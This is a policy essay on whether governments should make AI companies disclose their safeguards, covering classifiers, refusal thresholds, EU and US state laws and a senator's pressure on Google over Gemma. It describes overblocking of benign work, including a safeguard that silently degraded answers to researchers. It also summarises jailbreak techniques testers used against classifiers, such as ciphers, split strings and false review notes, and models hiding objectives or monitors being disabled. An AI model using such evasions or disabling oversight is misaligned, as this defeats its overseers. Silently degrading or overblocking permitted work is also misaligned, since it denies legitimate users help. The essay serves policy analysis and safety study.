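# When governments require AI companies to disclose their safeguards: risks of evasion and censorship

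## Safeguards and the ways governments ask to see them

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, such as working code for a cyberattack or directions for growing a dangerous virus. Companies that sell AI systems train them to refuse such requests, run separate filters over users' messages and the system's replies, restrict or ban accounts, and search past conversations for misuse. They keep many of the details secret, but governments increasingly ask to see them. Some governments pass laws that make companies publish or file descriptions of their safety measures, some test the systems themselves, and some ask companies to disclose the details voluntarily. Disclosure can show whether a safeguard is real, but it can also help the people the company is trying to stop and give officials a way to decide what an AI system will say.

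A regulator might ask an AI company for its safety classifier, the threshold score above which the classifier blocks content, and the list of topics the company's system refuses. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, gave early versions of its classifiers to two government bodies that test AI systems, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also gave them details of the design and specific examples of prohibited requests. The testers found that a false note claiming human review could get a request past the classifier, and Anthropic fixed the vulnerability.

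But if the same file leaked, an attacker could start with the same information as the testers. An official more worried about embarrassing answers than about weapons could try to add topics to the list of those the model refuses. How much each of these people gains depends on which of the three items they get and what other safeguards the system has.

### One request, several layers

Suppose a user pastes the source code of a firm's login page into an AI system and asks it to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The firm's own security tester and a thief could both make this request in identical words.

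The first safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests, which the developer does long before the user types anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, reports that for biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt.

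An input classifier then reads the request and scores it, and the system blocks anything above the threshold. The user may still get an answer. According to Anthropic, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8.

If a request slips through, an output classifier reads the model's answer as it is being written. Anthropic's earlier output classifier judged the answer alone. Attackers exploited this by telling the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an "exchange" classifier that fixes this by reading the answer together with the question. Running a large classifier over everything takes a lot of compute, so a lighter screen checks all traffic and passes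 only suspicious exchanges to the large one. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage system. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the answer belongs to a forbidden part of the company's list of threats.

Account controls depend on who is asking. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk and a looser one to security researchers it has vetted. A vetted researcher and an attacker could therefore send the same request and get different answers. The sorting is imprecise, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the extra checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

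Monitoring comes last, after the conversation is over. Forty questions in a week, each covering one piece of a break-in, are stronger evidence of misuse than a single question about a login flaw. According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to catch misuse spread over many requests.

The regulator's letter therefore covers less than it seems to. A classifier that misses one attack in ten may be good enough if the company bans people after their fifth attempt, but may be dangerous if nobody reads the logs. The list of refused topics is similarly limited, because the system refuses different things for different accounts.

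### Four categories and a deliberate margin of error

In cybersecurity, harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. After Fable 5's release, Anthropic published the scheme its cyber classifiers use to sort requests into four categories.

Prohibited use covers work that is far more useful to attackers than to defenders: ransomware, malware, hidden channels for controlling hijacked machines, and moving stolen data out of a victim's network. The classifiers are meant to block all of it, even though defenders use some of these techniques.

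High-risk dual use covers tasks such as developing exploits or moving from one compromised machine to the next, which are the daily work of people whom firms hire to break into their own systems. Whether these tasks are honest or criminal depends only on who does them and with whose permission, which a classifier mostly can't detect. Anthropic blocks this category too, until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. The login-page request falls in this category because it is for an exploit.

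Low-risk dual use tends to be defensive. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign use covers debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

One of these lines can move without Anthropic changing the rule. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. Each time a competitor releases a better model, some requests should drop from high-risk to low-risk. A regulator who read the rule in June and again in December would see the same words, but the boundary might have moved.

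The classifiers also block a large fraction of the requests Anthropic considers low-risk and some it considers benign, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this the "safety margin." The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. For biology it went further and blocked almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut the number of blocked biology requests in its tests by about 85%.

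The margin also affects what counts as a failure. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had got past the guardrails against cyberattacks almost at once. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreaks reported so far had only unlocked work in the margin, where the blocked work is very unlikely to be harmful. Both accounts can be true, because people did get past the filter but may have got little of harm from it. An outsider can't judge how harmful the results were without knowing where the margin ends, and the published categories don't show that. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence for the safeguards, though readers have only the company's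 report of it.

### What moving a threshold does

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. A company receives 100,000 requests a day that involve cybersecurity, of which 100 are truly harmful. Its classifier scores each request between 0 and 1, and the company can choose the score at which it blocks requests.

| Block above | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one caught |
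|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 400 | n/a |
| 0.5 | 90 | 3,000 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 15,000 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more harmful requests but also blocks 2,600 more people doing ordinary work. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches 8 more harmful requests and blocks another 12,000 people. At that point only about one blocked request in 150 is harmful. Whether this is worth it depends on the harm, since few people would accept it to prevent spam but quite a few might to prevent a new pathogen.

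Real figures show a similar pattern. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards on. The older one refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. (The two systems differ in more than a threshold, so this is a loose comparison.)

A better classifier can refuse fewer harmless queries while also blocking more harmful ones, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. Anthropic's newer design cut refusals of harmless queries from 0.38% to 0.05%, and the people the company hired to attack it found serious vulnerabilities less often than before.

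A regulator who learns only that a company blocks above a score of 0.5 has learnt almost nothing, because the score has no meaning outside the classifier that produced it. For their tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first chose an acceptable refusal rate, 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection called WildChat, and then set the threshold that produced it. A regulator with the table above could argue with the company about whether it had chosen its threshold well.

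### A ladder of detail

The table below lists ways a company can disclose a safeguard, roughly from least to most revealing, for three kinds of reader: a checker who honestly wants to know whether the safeguard works, an attacker who wants to get past it, and a censor, meaning an official who wants to control what the system says. System prompts are the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has a classifier's weights can run a copy of it.

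| The company reveals | An honest checker learns | An attacker learns | A censor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic categories | which dangers the company has considered | little that a few tries wouldn't show | which subjects are missing from the list |
| Rule text | where the company means to draw each line | how to phrase a request so that it looks permitted | which sentences to ask the company to change |
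| System prompts | whether the instructions match the published rules | wording to imitate or contradict | a quick place to insert a new instruction |
| Error rates | how often the safeguard fails on the company's own test | which subjects have the weakest cover | how much wrongful blocking users already tolerate |
| Test questions | whether the error rates mean anything | what the company checks, and so what it may have missed | a ready-made exam to which to add political questions |
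| Thresholds | how the company weighs missed harm against blocked work | how far a prompt must bring its score down | a way to block more without touching the written rules |
| Classifier weights | how the classifier treats any request the checker cares to try | a private copy to practise on, with no account to lose | whether the company has made the changes it was told to make |

The items in the table help censors, attackers and honest checkers to different degrees. A censor has most of what they need by the second row, because changing what a system says mainly takes knowledge of its rules. An attacker gains most from the items near the bottom. An honest checker learns little from the rules, which record what the company intends, and a lot from error rates and test questions, which help show whether the safeguards work. A government that asks only for the refusal policy (the company's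 written rules on what its system should decline to do) is asking for something that poses a modest security risk, proves little about safety, and is very useful for steering what the system says.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades the detail of disclosures about safety measures a little differently, in three levels. A minimal disclosure lists the safeguards in place and the kinds of incident that the company tracks. A substantial one adds error metrics, thresholds and the design of the filters. A comprehensive one adds direct access to the classifiers and the data used to train refusals, including collections of attack prompts. The paper puts the system prompt at the minimal level, and Anthropic seems to agree, since it publishes its own and doesn't count extracting one as a security risk.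 So the third row could well sit higher, at least for a company that doesn't keep secrets in its system prompt.

Error rates should appear alongside the test questions, because a checker who sees only the percentages can't tell what they measure. In OpenAI's own biology evaluation, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to severe requests, relying only on the model's training. SecureBio tested the model with safeguards switched on and got the 82.9% quoted above. Both figures could be correct, because the two tests used different questions and different standards for what should be refused.

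A government can check a classifier without obtaining a copy of it. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's warheads. The company ran hundreds of invented prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which confirmed that the scores matched the correct labels.

The risk of disclosing a detail also depends on which layer of protection it describes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) separates the practices that shape a model's behaviour in training from the safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing how a company trains its models will generally not expose a specific weakness, but describing its monitoring or classifiers might. OpenAI draws a similar line in what it publishes.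 Its system card for Astra summarises an internal safeguards report and leaves out information that attackers could use.

AI companies have already given governments most of the kinds of access listed in the table. Anthropic let the CAISI and UK AISI testers see classifier scores as they worked, so they could adjust an attack and watch the score fall. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK AISI, including its internal biology policy, the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and the option to switch off individual safeguards. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of this, which is true as long as the material stays where the company sent it. Custody risk is the chance that a government leaks, loses or misuses what it has received, and it grows with every row of the table.

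### Five kinds of demand

The same information can reach a government by quite different routes.

- A public reporting law makes companies publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to post a framework on their websites that describes, among other things, how they reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- A confidential filing goes to officials and stops there. New York's RAISE Act requires quarterly summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models.
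- Inspection or testing lets officials try the system for themselves, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Anthropic's classifiers.
- A procurement condition ties disclosure to a sale. A ministry might, for instance, refuse to buy a chatbot until it has read the supplier's refusal policy.
- An informal request has no legal form at all. An official rings the company and asks what its system says about an election.

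A company can in theory refuse an informal request made by phone, and it can turn down a government contract if it can do without the money, but either refusal has consequences. It therefore makes sense to count as compelled any disclosure a company makes because of a law, an order, a contract condition or a credible threat, and to judge an informal request by what would probably happen if the company refused. The routes also differ in visibility, since anyone can read a framework on a website but the public may never learn that a phone call took place.

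Legal routes currently give governments less detailed access to safeguards than voluntary ones do. For models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what information developers must disclose. Officials received classifier scores and internal policy through testing arrangements that the companies had agreed to. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes the collaborations as voluntary and says they gave AISI non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

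### Seeing a safeguard and changing it

Arguments about disclosure often run together three things: telling the public, telling a state, and obeying a state.

Disclosing safeguards to the public brings in people whom no official would think to consult. At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards lowered the quality of its answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models, without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that researchers complained and Anthropic quickly changed the safeguard to switch such users openly to a weaker model. Even a full and accurate description in a confidential filing could have drawn no complaints, because those researchers would not have seen it.

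Private disclosure, to the government but not the public, suits details that would help attackers. But the public must then trust the government as well as the company. How much trust this requires depends partly on the method of disclosure. For example, an official can test a safeguard under set limits without keeping a copy.

The power to order changes is separate from both. UK AISI has seen more of these safeguards than almost anyone outside the companies, but it can't make a developer change them. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every user, and it didn't need a copy of a classifier to do so. Information does allow more exact orders. An official who has the rule text can demand different wording, and one who has the test questions can check that the company has complied. China's filing system for chatbots combines disclosure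 with permission to launch, so a company there can't easily show its refusals to the state without also submitting them for approval.

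## The case for showing governments how safeguards work

When an AI company announces that its safeguards work, almost nobody outside the company can check. The company gains from the claim whether or not it is true, because customers and politicians prefer a safe product. If the claim is false, much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with malware the model wrote. Supporters of disclosure to governments base their case on these facts, and they don't need to believe that companies lie. An honest company can also run mostly tests it expects to pass and stop looking for problems once the results are good.

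*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended "trust but verify": companies would publish information to standards that policymakers set, and outsiders would test the claims. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. From the history of consumer products and energy, the report concluded that a state can draw on an industry's expertise and still need "robust mechanisms to independently verify safety claims and risk assessments".

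Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that scientists outside AI companies would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. Cotra writes mainly about the danger that people lose control of AI systems. Outside scientists would suffer from such a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from going faster. A company setting a classifier's threshold has a similar incentive to block less, because each harmless request it blocks annoys a customer and most of the people it protects aren't customers.

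Cotra also points out that most of the claims companies make about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove. A statement like "our safeguards are strong" has the same problem, because no test result could contradict it. To check it, a government would first have to get the company to specify which requests the safeguards should stop, how often, and against how skilled an attacker.

Outside readers can catch mistakes even in fairly specific claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument from February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed how its staff used the models, and its summary counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but it accepted that the risk was very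 low because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release. A reader who saw only Anthropic's conclusion would not have known about the minor miscount or the more important weaknesses of the survey.

### Why using the system is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors miss a lot if they can only send prompts and read answers, as a government could with an ordinary customer account. With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt most raises the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model a little to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Documents such as the developer's own test results also help by showing the auditor where to look.

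Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can't provide it. A model that hides an objective during testing "generates the same behavioural record as a model that never had it", so more tests of the same kind don't help. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if an independent party can't repeat the check under similar conditions or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

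They then compared the kind of access that each of 21 laws, codes and other instruments seems to assume with the access outside testers routinely get, and called the difference the "audit gap". All seven instruments they discuss in detail had one. They judged that better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models, but that for California's SB 53 no outside tester yet had the necessary access at scale. They acknowledge that these ratings involve some judgement, because someone has to decide what a vaguely worded law assumes.

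The argument is strong for some claims about safeguards and weak for others. Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary testing is often adequate for narrow claims, including claims about robustness to specified attacks. For example, a tester with the requests and an account can check the claim that a classifier blocks 95% of the requests in a particular set. It is harder to check that nobody can get past the classifier, because the tester may not have thought of the right attack. Knowing how the classifier works makes the search for that attack faster. A model may also behave well only while someone is testing it, but that problem arises mainly for the large model behind the classifier, and for claims that monitoring would catch that model if it misbehaved.

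Some of the evidence Seth and Sankarapu cite concerns refusals. Researchers who studied the internals of models that reason at length before answering found that the internal signal to refuse dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer. A tester without access to the internals sees only that the model complied. In other work, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which current rules don't give to independent testers. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to be conclusive, so even a government with full access would still have some doubt.

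Outside testers also have trouble knowing what they have tested. A model's public name can stay the same while the company changes its weights, system prompt or misuse classifiers. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations, across six model names and two months, of a configuration code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. The code wasn't stable enough to identify one fixed system under any of the names, even where the name included a date. A new code may reflect only a change of hardware or serving software, so this doesn't show that OpenAI kept altering its safeguards. But a regulator who tested a safeguard in March can't tell from the name whether the same safeguard is running in May. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a company that learns which questions the auditor asks and tunes a changed system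 to answer them as before, which an auditor with only an account might never notice.

### What government testers found

The best evidence that access helps comes from the tests that CAISI and UK AISI ran on Anthropic's classifiers, before and after the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then add protections and adjust the attack until it worked again. Anthropic also gave them a list of known weaknesses so they didn't need to rediscover them.

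Besides the false note about human review, the testers found that they could hide harmful requests from the classifiers with ciphers and swapped characters. They could also break a harmful string into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a longer text. They built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation in a way the classifiers didn't detect. Anthropic decided that the design was at fault and restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than just blocking that encoding. Later the testers built a program that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

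These are real faults that Anthropic had missed or had not found in time. It credits the result partly to the testers' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence work and how attackers operate, and partly to the depth of their access. But the account is Anthropic's own, and it gives no figures for how long each attack took or how many attempts failed. Nobody ran a second team without the inside information for comparison, so it is hard to say how many of the faults ordinary testing would have found. Anthropic also chose to take part. A firm with worse safeguards would have more reason to decline, which is the main argument for giving governments a legal right to inspect them.

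### What the public version left out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through their own misbehaviour. Part of the argument concerns how the company monitors models it uses internally. In the public version, Anthropic admits that this monitoring misses some of the work models do as agents and can be disabled in simple ways. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

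Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the argument after reading the internal version. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

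A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold the details, since a future model could learn from them how to switch off a monitor. That risk makes this a good case for private disclosure. The evidence is still limited, because the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report, and the public can't see the examples that changed their minds. A more direct test also supports private disclosure. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

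METR is a private body, so a sceptic could say that all this supports outside review, not disclosure to governments. Supporters answer that METR works by invitation. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review or veto its publication, but did neither. The following month it used its right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers.

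That assessment was about the pace of research, not safeguards, but it provides a clear example of a public statement that sounded surer than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public statement wasn't false, but a regulator deciding whether to act would still have wanted the longer private report.

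### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a government the right to inspect safeguards itself. Under Article 55, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) must test them against attacks, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Four other provisions determine what officials see.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask for the documents a company has prepared to comply with the Act, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose. The Commission could ask for refusal policies, error rates or thresholds if it explained why it needed them, though the article doesn't mention any of these. A company that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

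Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so when documents aren't enough or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This partly answers Casper and colleagues' objection, although a lot depends on the terms of access.

Article 78 requires officials and their experts to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for strictly necessary data, must protect it against intruders, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The idea is that the Commission promises secrecy and the company can't refuse a request just because the material is secret.

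**The Code of Practice** should give the AI Office a lot of information without the office having to request it. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release the model. In it, they describe their safeguards and the limits of those safeguards, and explain why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. They also cover how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in work on other models. The AI Office gets the full text, except anything that national security law requires the company to remove. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can cut details that would make its safeguards easier to defeat.

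The duties on companies began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, the Commission has had these powers for four months, so the case for them rests much more on the text of the Act than on any record of their use.

### What California and New York require

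California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they decide whether their measures are adequate, and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can meet these requirements without revealing any error rates or test questions.

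Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public records requests.

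Companies may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. This rule suits safeguards fairly well, because a company can hide wording that would help an attacker, but readers can see that something is missing and an investigator may later obtain it.

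SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This may be the law's most important provision for the verification argument, since a company that exaggerates its safeguards now risks a penalty if it is found out. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which isn't much for a firm of this size. The law took effect in January 2026, so its enforcement record is less than a year long.

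Seth and Sankarapu say that SB 53 "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of SB 1047, which would have required outside safety checks and a way to shut models down. That is mostly fair, though they list civil penalties among the things California gave up, and SB 53 does include some. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers, saying that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

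Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's model. Large developers must publish a framework, with similar room for redactions, and report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies could challenge either state's law as compelled speech, as X did with a California law on how platforms report their moderation.

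### Whether anyone can use the information

One practical objection is that officials won't know what to do with the disclosures. California's reports go to an agency that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It could easily file the quarterly summaries and forget about them, while companies cited them as proof of state oversight. That would arguably be worse than no disclosure, because weak safeguards would look as if somebody had checked them.

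Supporters can reply that governments have already shown they can hire the right people. Testers at CAISI and UK AISI found vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own engineers had missed. Some checks also don't need a large staff. Three named reviewers at METR, working from a single document, saw that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. The Commission can appoint outside experts under Article 92. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their work when they expected an audit, so a regulator might do some good even without reading very much.

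These replies are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the objection. UK AISI and CAISI have demonstrated the skill, but the tests described here depended on the companies' consent. California and New York can compel reports but have yet to show that they can evaluate them. The Commission has the broadest powers of these bodies but has barely begun to use them. A government's expertise can also shift to other subjects when its priorities change. Seth and Sankarapu note that in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and the United States replaced its own safety institute with CAISI. They see both changes as a move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

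### What the argument takes for granted

Even if the staff are good enough, the argument depends on the recipient keeping secrets. Article 78 obliges officials to protect the information they hold, but a legal duty doesn't stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and punishing the official responsible wouldn't undo a leak. California exempts its reports from public records requests but may share incident reports with other state agencies and the federal government, so more people have to keep them secret.

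The argument for disclosure also assumes that the recipient won't use what it learns to decide what AI systems say. SB 53 is fairly safe in this respect because California can punish a false description of a safeguard but can't use the law to order a company to change one. But this also makes the law weaker, since an honest company could accurately describe a poor classifier and keep using it. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and security but also to "society as a whole", and the Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An official acting in good faith would use these powers to get a faulty bioweapons classifier repaired, but a less scrupulous successor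 might decide that answers critical of the government were manipulation, and would already have the company's rules and test questions.

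## The case against private disclosure, and the case for publishing instead

Some critics of government inspection doubt that officials will keep what they learn secret, and others expect officials to use it to steer what AI systems say. A third group agrees that someone should check the companies, but thinks the public should do it and should also see what governments ask for. All three positions depend on claims about how attackers, officials and companies behave, which are easier to pick out as numbered premises.

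### More copies to steal

People who object on security grounds reason roughly as follows.

1. Some safeguards work partly because attackers don't know the details.
2. Every government that holds those details gives a thief one more place to look, and the company can't control how well that government guards them.
3. Some governments carry out cyberattacks themselves, so the recipient may be one of the attackers the company is trying to stop.
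4. Nobody can take back a leaked detail, and the safeguard stays weak until the company has rebuilt it.
5. So giving a government the details makes safeguards weaker, and a company should do it only if the check is worth more than the loss.

Companies already act as if the first premise were true when they leave specific weaknesses out of their public reports, as California's law allows. How much these details would help an attacker depends on how quickly the attacker could find them by trial and error.

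The risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance of losing control of the file in any year. A company that shares it with no one has about a 6% chance of a loss over three years. If the company also gives copies to ten governments, the chance that at least one of the eleven holders loses control of it rises to about 49%. This assumes the holders are independent and equally careful, which they won't be. A spy agency that knows the file exists will probably try the weakest holder first, so one careless ministry could add more risk than nine careful ones. A company that shares voluntarily can leave that ministry out, but a company under a legal duty to share can't.

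The third premise raises a different problem, because confidentiality doesn't help if the authorised reader is the attacker. An intelligence agency that learns how a classifier recognises exploit code could use that knowledge to get exploit code. This is a greater worry with governments the company would never sell a model without safeguards to than with its home government, which can try to buy one or order the company to supply it. A company that gives its test questions to the UK and the EU will also have trouble explaining to a less friendly government why it won't do the same there, particularly if it has customers in that country.

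Supporters of inspection reasonably answer that secrecy also keeps a company's mistakes from being found. Anthropic could fix the flaws that the British and American testers found, whereas an attacker who found them first would have kept quiet. Private testers could do some of this work, but they would also add to the number of people who hold confidential details, and they work only when the company invites them.

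The objection is also much stronger against some disclosures than others. A company can write new test questions in a few weeks, but replacing a classifier takes longer. So the case against handing over weights or a list of unfixed flaws is strong, while the case against handing over error rates is fairly weak. The objection hardly applies when officials test the system and take nothing away.

### Seeing where refusals begin

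The civil-liberties objection would still apply if every government kept every secret.

1. The rules on what an AI system refuses affect what its users can read and write, including about politics.
2. An official who knows where refusals begin can ask the company to move that point, and can check whether it has.
3. Officials can hurt a company that says no, through investigations, contracts and bad publicity, even where they have no legal power over what its system says.
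4. A company that expects officials to look will therefore change its rules to suit them before they ask.
5. So showing officials the rules gives them some control over speech, even if the law gives them none.

The third premise describes jawboning, in which officials, without a legal order, press a company to change what it carries or says. A witness from the Hoover Institution (2025) told the US Senate's Commerce Committee that the word means persuading or pressing someone "by the force of one's position of authority". The committee was looking into how officials had jawboned technology companies into silencing Americans. Three weeks later, at the committee's second hearing on the subject, a senator told Google to shut down an AI model.

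### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

The senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and the model was Gemma, which Google lets anyone download. At the hearing on 29 October 2025, Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a child-rape accusation against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, and claimed that she had defended him. Google's representative, Markham Erickson, replied that language models are known to "hallucinate", or make things up, and that Google was working on it.

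The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with a second example. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had made up an allegation, attached it to a campaign in the wrong decade, and linked to articles that didn't exist. She gave Google a week to explain what had happened and what it had done to remove political bias from its models. She also asked it to identify the "internal testing, guardrails, and content filters" that should have prevented the libel, and ended by repeating her demand from the hearing that Google "[s]hut it down until you can control it."

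On Friday night, a day after the letter, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models in a browser, WTMA reported. According to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*, Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers or for factual questions, and wanted to "prevent this confusion". Developers could still use the model.

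Jacob Mchangama, who runs the research group The Future of Free Speech, opens an essay on government censorship of chatbots with this episode. He argues that AI will soon be built into search engines, email and word processors, so officials who can pressure a few companies can affect much of what people read. He also cites the Dutch data protection authority, which warned before the 2025 national elections that chatbots gave voters "unreliable and clearly biased" advice, tilted towards far-left and far-right parties.

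Google's withdrawal of Gemma is not a clear example of censorship. A false accusation of rape isn't a political opinion, and Google had a decent reason to withdraw a developers' tool that people were using to look up facts. But Blackburn's letter combined the libel complaint with a much broader complaint about bias against conservatives and a request for the company's filters. Outsiders can't tell which part of the letter led Google to act.

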